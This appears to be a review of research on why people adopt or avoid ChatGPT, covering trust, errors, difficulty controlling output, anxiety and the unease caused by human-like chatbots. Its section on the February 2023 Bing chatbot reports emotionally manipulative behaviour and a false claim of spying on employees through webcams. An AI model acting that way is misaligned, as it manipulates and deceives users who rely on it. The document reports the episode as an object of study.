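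Even the strong link between trust and intention may be partly an effect of the questionnaire. Choudhury and Shamszare define trust as willingness to take chances on ChatGPT's recommendations, and one of the statements they use to measure intention is about willingness to make decisions based on those recommendations. They checked whether the two scales measure different things, using a ratio that is close to 1 when the scales measure nearly the same thing. The ratio for trust and intention was 0.896, just under their limit of 0.90.

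The trust score also measures more than accuracy. Some of its statements are about competence and reliability, while others are about honesty, transparency and the protection of private information. Two users could have the same low score, one because ChatGPT makes up facts and the other because it collects data.

*The Impact of Performance Expectancy, Workload, Risk, and Satisfaction on Trust* (2024), a second paper by Choudhury and Shamszare, examines what predicts trust in ChatGPT. Its dates, sample size and breakdown of users all match those of the first paper, so it almost certainly uses the same survey and can't count as independent confirmation. The strongest predictor was performance expectancy, roughly how useful people find ChatGPT (β = 0.598). Satisfaction (0.165) and the belief that the benefits outweigh the risks (0.114) were weaker predictors. Low trust may therefore sometimes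 result from having found little use for ChatGPT.

### Do errors drive people away?

Among Jordanian pharmacists, ChatGPT users were, if anything, more worried about its inaccuracy than non-users, the opposite of what we would expect if inaccuracy kept people from using it. Abu Hammour, Alhamad and colleagues (2023) surveyed 359 pharmacists through Facebook and WhatsApp in May and June 2023 for *ChatGPT in pharmacy practice*. Seventy-three percent were worried about errors in its responses. The researchers also combined five concerns (errors, misleading answers, bias, privacy and security) into one score and classed each person's concern as high or low.

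Concern was high among 79.8 percent of the pharmacists who had heard of ChatGPT and 64.2 percent of those who hadn't or weren't sure. Abu Hammour and colleagues suggest that exaggerated stories had alarmed people who knew of ChatGPT but hadn't used it. A simpler explanation may be that people who have never heard of ChatGPT have little reason to agree or disagree with statements about it. Answering "neutral" to all five statements would give a score of 10 out of 15, below the cut-off of 12 for high concern.

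In the published figures, 80 percent of the 180 pharmacists who used ChatGPT in their work at least occasionally had high concern, compared with 70 percent of the 179 who never did. The differences between the groups, from frequent users to those who never used it, fell just short of statistical significance, but they don't support the idea that the most worried pharmacists stayed away. Pharmacists who saw more benefits in ChatGPT also tended to have slightly more concerns, perhaps because those who had thought about it most could name more of both.

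Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested more directly how people react when they see a machine make a mistake. Participants made forecasts, such as how well business students would do on their course, then chose whether their pay would depend on the forecasts of a statistical model or those of a person, often themselves. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts, including wrong ones, chose it less often than those who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the human forecaster. People also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. The researchers named this reaction algorithm aversion.

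Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people often prefer a machine's advice. Participants estimated things like a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice, and could then change their estimate. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. The preference was weaker when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with forecasting experience.

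The two findings are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants hadn't seen the algorithm fail before they decided how far to follow it. People may trust a machine a good deal at first, then quickly lose that trust once they see it make errors. That would fit the Greek students who tried GPT-4o, nearly all of whom believed at first that it was never wrong. Studies would need to follow the same users over months to find out whether the loss of trust lasts.

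ChatGPT users are in a different position from the people in the forecasting experiments, though. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants how accurate the forecasts had been, while someone who gets a false date from ChatGPT may never find out. Participants also had to accept or reject the model for a single kind of task, whereas a ChatGPT user who catches it inventing a reference can stop asking for references and still use it to write e-mails.

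## Does difficulty controlling the output keep people away?

Many ChatGPT users find it hard to get the answer they want. *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a review of research on writing instructions for language models, lists as a typical complaint that the models seem powerful but hard to control. But there is little evidence that this difficulty makes people stop using ChatGPT. Neither Pew nor Eurostat offered it as a reason for not using chatbots, and most studies of the problem are about students or programmers who were using the tools.

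### Control over using ChatGPT and control over what it writes

Output control is easy to confuse with perceived behavioural control, a person's belief that they are able to use the tool at all. The difference is clearest in the statements that respondents rate. The first three below are from the perceived behavioural control scale in Venkatesh and colleagues' 2003 questionnaire, and the last is from Davis's ease-of-use scale.

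| Statement | What it is about | Answer from someone who has full access but always gets the wrong tone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I have control over using the system" | Freedom | Agree |
| "I have the resources necessary to use the system" | Resources | Agree |
| "I have the knowledge necessary to use the system" | Skill | Probably agree |
| "easy to get the system to do what I want it to do" | Output control | Disagree |

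A translator whose firm pays for ChatGPT and encourages her to use it could give the first three statements the highest rating, even if she has given up on it for advertising copy because every draft sounds like an instruction manual. An office worker whose employer blocks ChatGPT would give low ratings, even if he gets exactly what he wants from it at home. A study of perceived behavioural control would therefore detect his lack of access at work but not her difficulty controlling the output.

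The statement about knowledge comes closest to covering both ideas, since getting good output takes some skill. But respondents may take it to mean knowing how to open the website and type a question, which almost anyone can learn quickly.

### Why the output is hard to control

ChatGPT's output is hard to control partly because prompts, the text users give a language model, leave a lot out when written in ordinary language. Someone who types "write to my landlord about the broken heating" hasn't mentioned the letter's length, its tone, the earlier phone calls, or whether to threaten legal action. The model has to fill these gaps, and it tends to use whatever is most usual.

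Suppose a letter involves five such choices, and the model picks what the user wants 80 percent of the time on each. It will get all five right in about a third of letters (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If the user settles two of the choices in the prompt, the share rises to about half (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). A better model that guesses right 90 percent of the time would get all five right in 59 percent of letters without any extra instructions. Better models reduce the problem but don't remove it, and people with unusual tastes benefit least.

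Some changes are also hard to put into words. *DimSteer* (2026), a paper on controlling the style of AI writing, points out that the changes writers want are often about style or feeling rather than facts. A request to make a letter "warmer", for example, leaves the degree of warmth up to the model.

Another reason is that the same prompt can produce different answers, because a language model usually picks each piece of text partly at random from the likely continuations. Kelly and colleagues found that the newest models are quite consistent on questions with one right answer, but two drafts of a letter may still differ in tone or layout. Someone who needs forty product descriptions in one format may find this variation frustrating.

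The variation also makes it hard to learn which wording works. If a prompt gives a good result half the time, a user who adds "please" after a bad result has an even chance of a good one on the next try, even if "please" makes no difference. Finding out whether it helps would take many attempts, which few people have a reason to make. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a paper on programming with AI, describes people "prompting in the dark", with no correct answer to compare against and no clear memory of what worked before. It adds that vague prompts produce generic text, while very specific ones can constrain the model too much.

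The prompting skills people do learn may not stay useful. *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026), which compares ways to structure prompts, finds that the best prompts differ between models and tasks. Stronger models may gain less from elaborate prompts, which would help beginners but could leave people who learned to write them in 2023 with a skill they no longer need.

### Studies of people writing prompts

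The best-known early study is *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023), which observed people without AI expertise trying to improve a chatbot by rewriting its instructions. Participants tried wordings as they thought of them instead of testing them systematically, drew broad conclusions from single successes or failures, and expected the chatbot to take instructions the way a person would. Models then followed instructions less well than today's, so the study is better evidence of how people approach the task than of how often they now fail.

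Later work suggests that beginners struggle mostly because they leave necessary information out of their prompts. *Substance Beats Style* examined how beginning programming students edited prompts that asked a model for code. The information in a prompt predicted whether the prompt worked, while poor technical vocabulary was only correlated with failure. Students often got stuck making trivial edits, such as rewording a sentence when the prompt lacked a fact the model needed.

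Experience doesn't remove the difficulty. *Prompts as Software Engineering Artifacts* (2025) asked people who write prompts for software tasks what they found hard. Sixty-eight percent named choosing the right level of detail, and 47 percent named making sure the model understood the context. The most common remedy, mentioned by 80 percent, was to make the instructions more explicit, which usually means writing more.

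In *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches* (2026), students described programs in ordinary language and a model wrote the code. Some were frustrated at having to rephrase a request many times, and one said the task "needed more work than just writing the code itself". Another resubmitted the same description because the differences between the results showed what the model hadn't understood. Among the strategies 174 students used to refine their prompts after a failure, only writing code in the prompt was significantly correlated with the number of problems solved. The correlation was weak (0.20), and only 12 students used that strategy.

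Trouble with output seems to bother a minority enough for them to mention it when given the chance. *Generative artificial intelligence prompting strategies among Chinese university students across academic tasks* (2026) included an optional open question about difficulties, which 12.8 percent of respondents answered. Of those, 40 percent, or about 5 percent of everyone surveyed, wrote about getting the tool to understand what they meant, and 23.3 percent wrote about wording the prompt. The number who commented was probably small, since the main percentages all match whole numbers of people in a group of 30. Only 13.3 percent of those who commented mentioned checking facts, but the question was about prompting, so this doesn't mean that students care more about control than accuracy.

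None of these findings show whether the difficulty made people use the tools less, but for short tasks it easily could. Suppose each round of prompting and reading takes 3 minutes and a third of drafts are good enough. The user will need three rounds on average, or 9 minutes. That is longer than it takes to write a 6-minute e-mail by hand, but much shorter than the hour a report might take. People may therefore keep using ChatGPT for long tasks and stop using it for short ones.

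### What users report

Budhiraja, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *It's not like Jarvis, but it's pretty close!*, surveyed 480 computer science students at three Indian universities in 2023 and interviewed 17 from a wider group. Several interviewees found prompts tedious to write. One complained of needing four or five sentences to tell ChatGPT what a person would understand from one. Some said using ChatGPT took longer than a Google search, partly because they had to check the answers.

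The survey couldn't show how common these complaints were because its closed-list question about challenges had no option for output control. The nearest options were that ChatGPT wasn't conversational enough, chosen by 10 percent of students, and that its interface was inefficient, chosen by 9 percent. Seventy-five percent chose incorrect and unreliable answers as a challenge. Forty-four percent ran into problems often or very often, yet 67 percent used ChatGPT daily or weekly. At most nine students reported not using it because they didn't know how, which is a lack of perceived behavioural control.

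*Motivations, Barriers, and the Potential of AI in Physical Activity Apps* (Choudhry, Mshvelidze and colleagues, 2026) reports hour-long interviews with 20 Americans aged 65 or over, held between May 2024 and January 2025. One man who had experimented with ChatGPT described a similar struggle to "get it to do exactly what I wanted". When it failed, he couldn't tell whether he had reached its limits or it hadn't understood him, which left it unclear whether he should give up or rephrase his request.

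He was the only one of the 20 to describe this, and the interviews were mainly about exercise apps. Choudhry and colleagues present his remark as an example of how bad experiences lead to concerns about accuracy, but it could just as well be an example of difficulty controlling the output. Some of the concern about accuracy in other studies may also come from people who got an answer to a question they hadn't meant to ask.

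Another participant, talking about health apps that give orders, wanted to control his phone and not have it control him. His complaint was about independence, which better output from ChatGPT would not address.

*Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (Sikorski, Łukasik and colleagues, 2025) leaves out output control, although the study was designed to find barriers. The researchers surveyed 296 Polish students in February and March 2025 and developed the AGAWA scale, which measures attitudes to generative AI as a kind of colleague using four statements rated from 1 to 7. Two are about whether companies gain from using generative AI and should use it as much as possible, one is about whether it will support the respondent's own work, and one is about moral objections.

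The researchers then compared the AGAWA scores with three possible barriers:

| Barrier | Correlation with a positive attitude |
| --- | --- |
| Fear of interacting with AI | −0.56 |
| Unease about AI with human-like traits | −0.44 |
| Belief that humans are unique | −0.23 |

Students who feared interacting with AI tended to have clearly worse attitudes toward it, while belief in human uniqueness was much more weakly correlated with attitudes. None of the three scales measures whether people can get the output they want. Sikorski and colleagues write that the statement about support at work also reflects effort expectancy and facilitating conditions, but one statement about helpfulness can't show whether a tool is easy to steer.

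Students with more positive attitudes also used generative AI more often, with a correlation of 0.57. (The results table gives −0.57, which must be a misprint, since the text and the hypothesis both have it as positive.) The researchers report how the three barriers correlate with attitude, but not with use. They conclude that reducing students' resistance should increase adoption, but using AI often may also make students less afraid of it.

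### Too rigid or too independent

De Freitas, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological factors underlying attitudes toward AI tools*, reviewed research on why people resist AI even when it would help them. They sort the reasons into five groups, two of which are about control: people see AI as opaque, emotionless, rigid, too autonomous, and not human.

The belief that AI is rigid is the barrier most closely related to difficulty controlling the output. In *Overcoming our psychological barriers to embracing AI*, a summary by one of the co-authors, Haslam (2023) writes that people often think AI tools can't learn or adapt to an individual, probably because older tools couldn't. People may believe this without having tried ChatGPT. One of the older Americans, for example, expected AI to offer only generalisations when she had specific questions about costs and waiting times. A demonstration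 might change her mind. Haslam also reports that calling a tool "machine learning" instead of an "algorithm" can increase its use.

People who do use ChatGPT often have nearly the opposite problem, because it will attempt almost anything in almost any style and they have to specify what they want. A rigid tool, such as a pocket calculator, is easy to control because it always responds in the same way.

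Autonomy, a tool's ability to act independently, can threaten people's need for control and safety. Letting people keep some control reduces this resistance, though too much control can make the results worse. The review covers self-driving cars, robots and recommendation systems as well as chatbots, and the fear makes more sense for a car than for a program that drafts a letter and waits for the user's next step. Someone who fears losing control of AI in general may still avoid ChatGPT, and better drafts won't reassure them.

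### Experiments with forecasts that people could adjust

The best evidence that control affects use comes from experiments with a statistical model, not a chatbot. People tend to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether they would be more willing to use one if they could change its forecasts.

In the first study, 288 people in a university laboratory forecast how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could earn up to $5 for accurate forecasts. They learned that a statistical model could make the forecasts for them, but it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most then had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's, and the researchers randomly varied how much those who chose the model could change its forecasts. The second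 study repeated the task online with 816 people and tighter limits on changes to the model's forecasts.

| Study | What people could change if they chose the model | Share who chose the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing | 32% |
| 1 | 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% |
| 1 | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| 2 | Nothing | 47% |
| 2 | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
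| 2 | Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 2 | Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

People were almost as willing to use a forecasting model when they had a little control over its forecasts as when they had a lot. Those who could change a forecast by at most 2 percentiles changed it by 1.33 on average, yet they chose the model far more often than people who could not change it at all.

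The third study, with 818 people, tested whether the effect lasted after people had used the model. Half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged for the first ten students, while the others could adjust them. After finding out how far off their forecasts had been, everyone chose a method for ten more students. Thirty percent of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12 percent of the others. Part of the gap may instead have arisen because people who could only use the model never made their own forecasts, and so never saw how bad those would have been.

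More control also made the forecasts less accurate. In the second round, people who could adjust them as much as they liked were off by 20.25 percentiles on average, compared with 17.90 for those with a limit of 10. The preference for control also applies to forecasts made by people. In a further experiment, the option to adjust raised the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21 to 41 percent, and the share who chose the algorithm's from 46 to 69 percent.

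People can already adjust what ChatGPT gives them, since anyone can delete a sentence from a draft or ignore the draft completely. This makes them more like the participants who could change the forecasts freely than those who could change nothing. But changing ChatGPT's output takes effort and may not work, whereas participants in the experiments only had to type a different number. Users who can't edit the output themselves are closer to the participants who could change nothing. Someone who can't program has to accept ChatGPT's code as it is or ask for another version, and the same is true of a Spanish translation for someone who doesn't speak Spanish.

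### What ChatGPT lets users adjust

OpenAI has added several features that could make the output easier to control. Custom instructions, introduced in 2023, let users specify once what ChatGPT should know about them and how it should answer. Memory lets ChatGPT draw on details from earlier conversations. Preset personalities, added in 2025, change its general manner.

All of these fill in some of the gaps a short prompt leaves. A teacher who always wants British spelling and one-page worksheets can put both in the custom instructions and stop repeating them. But settings can't supply what is new about each task, such as the facts about the landlord and the heating, and the same prompt can still produce different answers.

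OpenAI also uses its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, to influence how they fill the remaining gaps. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company made faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the document and said that instructions are usually the clearest signal of what people value. It dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. This could help people who write short prompts if the models' judgement is good, but the document states an aim and has no data on how often users get what they meant.

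It would be hard to tell from OpenAI's user numbers alone whether such features change how much people use ChatGPT. Heavy users are more likely to explore the settings, so people who use these features would probably use ChatGPT more than others even if the features had no effect. A fair test would give a feature to a random half of a group and compare how much the two halves used ChatGPT over the following months.

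*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) compared ordinary prompting with Malleable Prompting, an interface that aims to give users better control over their preferences and show how a change affects the text. All 12 participants used tools like ChatGPT every day for writing, and they rated their prompting skill at 5.17 out of 7 on average. Such experienced users can help to show whether the interface works, but not whether it would bring back someone who gave up after a few bad drafts.

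Settings also do little for people who have never used ChatGPT, because they have to open it to find the settings. The memory feature could even put some of these people off, because many non-users already worry about what happens to their personal information.

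## Does anxiety about technology keep people from using ChatGPT?

Some people are afraid of using ChatGPT, while others are comfortable using it but fear what AI will do to jobs and society. Researchers call both feelings anxiety, and some questionnaires mix them. In the surveys so far, each is at most weakly linked to the intention to use ChatGPT, and many people who worry about AI use it every week. Fear of using the tool is more likely to keep people away, but most of these surveys would miss the people who feel it most.

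### From computer anxiety to AI anxiety

Technology anxiety is unease or fear about using a technology oneself, and it is much older than chatbots. Its best-studied form is computer anxiety, which TheoryHub, an online guide to academic theories, defines as "apprehension, or even fear" at the possibility of using computers. The definition comes from a 2000 study by Venkatesh, who later led the work on UTAUT. He proposed that people first judge how easy a system will be from their existing feelings about computers: how much control they feel they have over them, how playful they are with them and how anxious computers make them. Someone who finds online banking frightening may therefore expect ChatGPT to be difficult before seeing it.

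AI anxiety is worry about what AI will do to jobs, society or one's future, whether or not one uses it. Researchers often measure it with Wang and Wang's AI Anxiety Scale. According to *It's Scary to Use It, It's Scary to Refuse It* (2025), a study of AI users, the scale covers worries about learning AI skills, losing jobs to AI, people becoming dependent on AI, and human-like AI. Worry about learning AI skills is a form of technology anxiety, so a high total score doesn't show which kind of anxiety a person has. Someone who dreads learning to use AI could score high, and so could a programmer who uses ChatGPT all day and expects it to take her job.

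The table shows statements from this scale and from a survey of Spanish university teachers.

| Statement | Used in | Kind of anxiety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Using ChatGPT intimidates me" | Teacher survey | Technology anxiety |
| "I am afraid to use ChatGPT" | Teacher survey | Technology anxiety |
| "Taking a class about the development of AI techniques/products makes me anxious" | AI Anxiety Scale | Technology anxiety |
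| "I am afraid that AI techniques/products will replace someone's job" | AI Anxiety Scale | AI anxiety |

### How anxiety could reduce use

Technology anxiety can lead people to avoid ChatGPT. Avoiding it brings relief, but they never find out whether their fears were justified, so the fear can last for years.

Other anxious people try ChatGPT, but with little confidence. After a poor answer, a confident user may blame the program or rephrase the question, while an anxious one may decide they aren't capable of using it and stop.

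AI anxiety can lead people to object to ChatGPT on principle. An illustrator who believes that AI companies are destroying her profession may refuse to use it even for a shopping list, although she could easily learn how. Patient lessons could help someone who is afraid of the program or lacks confidence, but they won't change the illustrator's mind.

### University teachers in Spain

Bolívar-Cruz and Verano-Tacoronte (2025), in *Is Anxiety Affecting the Adoption of ChatGPT in University Teaching?*, measured the two kinds of anxiety separately. In spring 2023 they asked 100 randomly chosen unit directors at Spanish public universities to pass a questionnaire on to their staff, and 249 teachers completed it. The teachers rated statements from 1 to 5 about three worries: using ChatGPT, its effect on students' learning, and the future of their profession. The researchers then estimated how well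 each worry predicted the intention to use ChatGPT, controlling for usefulness, ease of use, facilitating conditions and age. An asterisk marks statistically significant coefficients.

| Worry | Average rating | Correlation with intention | β, all teachers | β, women | β, men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Using ChatGPT | 2.17 | −0.30 | −0.065 | −0.148* | −0.008 |
| Students' learning | 3.49 | −0.38 | −0.077* | −0.183* | −0.035 |
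| Future of the profession | 1.97 | −0.11 | 0.026 | 0.069 | 0.009 |

Few teachers were afraid of using ChatGPT. Those who were had weaker intentions to use it, but the link almost vanished once the model included the other predictors. The belief that ChatGPT would be useful for one's career strongly predicted intention (β = 0.739), leaving little for anxiety to explain. That β may be partly inflated because the intention scale includes a statement of general approval, "I have a positive perception of ChatGPT". Anxiety could still weaken intentions indirectly by making ChatGPT seem less useful. Alternatively, teachers who saw no use for ChatGPT may never have tried it and found it more intimidating for that reason.

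Fear for one's job made no difference. Bolívar-Cruz and Verano-Tacoronte think this is because most teachers at Spanish public universities have secure jobs, and about two-thirds of their sample were permanent staff. Worry about students was the most common of the three and the only one with a significant coefficient in the whole sample. This anxiety is on behalf of other people and could easily turn into an objection on principle. For example, a lecturer who thinks ChatGPT stops students from learning to write may not want to be seen using it.

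The gender difference is less certain than it looks. Judging from the published statistics, only about 175 teachers answered every question used in the model, and roughly 74 of them were women. The women's coefficient for fear of using ChatGPT only just reached significance (p = 0.049). The researchers didn't test whether the women's coefficients differed from the men's. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that chance alone would produce gaps this large at least one time in ten.

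Technology anxiety also explains little of the gap between men's and women's intention to use ChatGPT. Men's intention averaged 3.48 out of 5 and women's 2.61, a difference of 0.87 points. Women rated their fear of using it 0.42 points higher than men did. Based on the coefficient for women, that extra fear would lower intention by about 0.06 points, or 7 percent of the gap.

### Worry, enthusiasm and the general public

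Lee, Jones-Jang and colleagues (2024) added emotions to UTAUT in *Who is using ChatGPT and why?*. They surveyed 1,004 American adults online in February 2023, choosing the sample to resemble the population in age, sex, education, income and ethnicity. ChatGPT was less than three months old, so most respondents had probably never used it, which makes the study more useful for understanding non-users than surveys that recruit only users.

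Respondents rated how worried, concerned and anxious they felt about ChatGPT, which the researchers combined into one negative score, and how enthusiastic they felt. In the model, emotions affect the general attitude to ChatGPT, which in turn affects the intention to use it. The total effects on intention were:

- usefulness: 0.23
- enthusiasm: 0.20
- social influence: 0.16
- resources and knowledge: 0.13
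- ease of use: 0.11
- belief that the risks outweigh the benefits: −0.11
- worry, concern and anxiety: −0.07

(The published table gives worry the positive effect and enthusiasm the negative one, but the text makes clear that the labels are the wrong way round.)

A person whose worry was one standard deviation above another's would score only about 0.07 points lower on a five-point scale of intention to use ChatGPT. The link was also weak before accounting for the other predictors, with a simple correlation of −0.13 between negative emotion and intention. Enthusiasm had nearly three times the effect of worry. This fits the surveys in which non-users mostly cite lack of interest, since a person can be neither worried about ChatGPT nor excited by it.

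Lee and colleagues also found no differences between demographic groups, including between men and women. There could still be a gender difference among Spanish lecturers, but this result is a reason not to assume one elsewhere. Their questions don't distinguish between the two kinds of anxiety, however, so a respondent who ticked "worried" might have been afraid of pressing the wrong button or of mass unemployment.

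Choi, Park and Suh (2023), in *Evaluating the Current State of ChatGPT and Its Disruptive Potential*, surveyed members of two Korean online communities devoted to AI. They found that AI anxiety did not significantly affect the intention to adopt ChatGPT, whereas usefulness, enjoyment and social influence did. But people whose anxiety had led them to avoid AI would be unlikely to join such a community.

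Surveys that recruit online probably miss many people with technology anxiety for a similar reason. The closest thing to a strong result is from the Polish students described earlier, but it linked fear of interacting with AI to attitudes to AI, not to use.

### Worried people who use it anyway

Worry about AI's future is common among regular ChatGPT users. *Effects of Large Language Model–Based Offerings on the Well-Being of Students* (Selim, Basu and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews of 42 to 75 minutes with 23 postgraduate students who used ChatGPT. Eight said it made them anxious and 11 were pessimistic about the future. Two students were in both groups, so 17 expressed at least one of these feelings.

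Many of the students were worried because ChatGPT worked so well. One was at first amazed by its essays, then afraid that it would surpass everyone at everything. Another said "I am feeding it data too" and saw no way out, yet used ChatGPT for every essay. Only one of the students quoted described holding back. That student said they tried not to use it for most writing, and mentioned others whose writing had got worse.

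Selim and colleagues interviewed only users, so their sample excluded anyone who had quit out of despair. The interviews show that a person can believe AI will end badly for humanity and still use it to do homework. They also suggest that using ChatGPT can cause AI anxiety, because some students became worried only after seeing what it could do.

Larger surveys have similar findings. Gottfried and colleagues found that 63 percent of American adults think AI is advancing too quickly, 19 percent think the pace is about right and 2 percent think it is too slow. Even if every non-user said "too quickly", about a quarter of chatbot users must have said so too. Among adults under 30, at least four in ten users must have said so, by the same calculation.

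Adults under 30 are also the age group most likely to use chatbots and most likely to expect AI to harm society:

| Group | Use a chatbot | Expect AI to have a negative effect on society |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 48% |
| Ages 30–49 | 61% | 39% |
| Ages 50–64 | 42% | 38% |
| Ages 65 and older | 23% | 35% |
| Lower income | 41% | 40% |
| Middle income | 49% | 42% |
| Upper income | 66% | 33% |

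Younger people are more pessimistic than older people about the technology's effect on society, yet they use chatbots more. This suggests that worry about society isn't a major barrier to use. Older people aren't more hopeful, though. Only 15 percent of those 65 and older expect a positive effect, about the same as among the young, and 21 percent aren't sure.

The pattern is different for income, since upper-income adults use chatbots most and are the least pessimistic. Asian Americans also have a high rate of use (70 percent), and relatively few expect harm to society (24 percent). Age and income affect use in many other ways, such as through schoolwork and office jobs, so differences between groups can't show how worry affects an individual's use. A better test would compare people of the same age and occupation who differ in how much they worry.

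Park (2026) reports in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that young people's concern about AI continues to rise and that they fear it will take jobs.

Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found an even larger overlap between worry and use in a May 2026 survey for Elon University. Sixty-five percent of American adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52 percent in early 2025, and 64 percent agreed that AI "will undermine our sense of purpose and meaning in life". At least 29 percent of adults, or about 45 percent of weekly users, must have done both. The only other answer offered was that AI would help people find greater purpose, so some who agreed may have been only mildly worried. The share of users is much higher than the 49 percent Pew found three months earlier, which suggests that the two surveys counted or reached users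 differently.

People can worry about what ChatGPT will do to society and still use it, because staying away does little to relieve that worry. A translator who expects AI to ruin her profession can't prevent that by refusing to use it, and she may lose clients to colleagues who work faster. But someone who is afraid of the program itself feels better as soon as they close it.

Pew didn't ask about fear of using chatbots, but it did ask users how confident they were. About 30 percent of all adults under 30 were extremely or very confident, compared with 6 percent of those 65 and older. Among users only, the shares were roughly 45 percent and 26 percent. Low confidence isn't the same as fear, but it is more common among adults 65 and older, who use chatbots least, while pessimism about society is less common among them.

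### When worry pushes people towards ChatGPT

Some people may use ChatGPT because they are anxious. One student interviewed predicted that many people "will have to use it to stay competitive" and wasn't sure this was a good thing. In South Korea, 60.9 percent of respondents in one survey were worried about AI replacing jobs, according to the news report *Generative AI Paid Subscriptions Increase Sevenfold Year-on-Year, Usage Becomes More Diverse*. Subscriptions grew despite this worry, though the growth doesn't show that the worried people were the ones who paid.

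*It's Scary to Use It, It's Scary to Refuse It* surveyed 242 people online in October 2024 and found some statistical support for a U-shaped relationship between AI use and anxiety, with anxiety lowest among moderate users and higher among light and heavy users. The paper suggests that some anxious people may use AI heavily because they fear no longer being competent. But heavy use could also make people anxious, for instance by making them feel dependent.

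The U-shape needs confirmation. It accounted for only 8.6 percent of the variation in AI anxiety. The printed coefficients put the bottom of the U at a usage score of 0.37, when the average was 4.42, so one of them is probably a misprint. People unfamiliar with AI tools didn't complete the survey, so the left of the U shows light users, not non-users. AI anxiety also had a correlation of 0.45 with a general tendency to dread stressful events, so the scale may partly measure an anxious temperament that has little to do with AI.

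Acceptance models could easily fail to identify people who adopt ChatGPT out of worry. The Spanish questionnaire measured usefulness partly by asking whether people agreed that knowing how to use ChatGPT would improve their career opportunities. A lecturer learning to use it for fear of falling behind would probably agree, and the fear would appear in the model as usefulness.

Opposite effects can also cancel out. Suppose fear of losing one's job raises the intention to use ChatGPT by 0.2 standard deviations in half of a workforce, who want to keep up, and lowers it by 0.2 in the other half, who want to avoid it. The average coefficient would be zero, although the fear had affected everyone. The coefficient of 0.026 for job fear among the Spanish teachers could result from a split like this, or it could mean that people with secure jobs had little to fear. To find out, researchers could ask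 people whether worry about AI makes them want to learn it or avoid it, then analyse the two groups separately.

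## Why do some people find a human-like chatbot creepy?

Some people are neither afraid of using ChatGPT nor worried about jobs, but still feel uneasy when a program writes to them as a person would. Researchers have four main explanations for what may cause this unease: a nearly human appearance, signs that a machine has feelings, not knowing what the machine might do, and a sense that it knows too much. Appearance can't explain much of the unease about a chatbot that only writes text. The explanation based on signs of feeling has the best support from experiments, but most of those experiments used robots or imaginary computers, not chatbots.

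### Bing in February 2023

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot built on an OpenAI model to its search engine, Bing. Kevin Roose, a journalist at The New York Times, talked with it for about two hours and asked about its "shadow self", the hidden side of a personality. The chatbot wrote that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was unhappy in his marriage. Roose described the conversation as deeply unsettling. According to The Verge, the chatbot also claimed to have spied on Microsoft's employees through their webcams. Within days, Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

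The chatbot had no face or voice, so text alone can unsettle people. But the case doesn't show how many users would have reacted as Roose did, and he had steered the conversation towards dark subjects himself. Some people enjoyed the same behaviour. The Verge described the chatbot in a headline as an emotionally manipulative liar and said that people loved it.

The four explanations make different predictions:

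| Source of the unease | A text chatbot should seem creepy when | A voice chatbot should seem creepy when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly human appearance | Hardly ever, since there is nothing to look at | Its voice is almost but not quite human |
| Signs of feeling | It writes as if it had emotions | It sounds as if it had emotions |
| Unclear intentions | The user can't tell what it is after | The same, or it speaks unexpectedly |
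| Being known too well | It brings up things the user doesn't remember telling it | The same, or it might always be listening |

Bing's messages fit the last three rows because they expressed love, took people by surprise and included a claim about spying. Researchers have to vary these one at a time to find out which of them matters.

### Nearly human looks and voices

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as the robots become more human-like, but only up to a point. A robot that looks almost human seems eerie, and people's liking for it drops sharply. Their liking recovers once the robot is nearly indistinguishable from a person. This dip is known as the uncanny valley.

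Researchers had reached no consensus on what causes the uncanny valley or how to study it, according to *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and Macdorman, 2022), which examined 468 studies and found that only 72 met its criteria. One difficulty is that comparing two robots can't reveal a dip in people's reactions as robots become more human-like. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025), a systematic review of research on eeriness and trust, cites a standard of at least five levels of human-likeness.

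ChatGPT's text has no appearance, so Mori's idea predicts little unease. If we extend the idea to writing, ChatGPT may already be past the valley, since its text is often hard to tell from a person's. But users know that the text comes from a machine, and that knowledge alone can matter. In an experiment in *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025), 204 people saw a picture of either a robot or a human. The researchers told some of those who saw a human that it was an advanced robot. These participants felt less comfortable about interacting with the supposed robot than others did with the human, but more comfortable than people who saw a robot that looked like a robot.

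Mori's idea applies more naturally to voices, because a voice can sound almost human and still pause in the wrong place. A mismatch, such as a cheerful tone when the news is bad, might also be unsettling. However, Alipour and colleagues found only two studies that tested sound alone, and cite research in which the most human-like speech didn't consistently seem eerie.

### Machines that seem to feel

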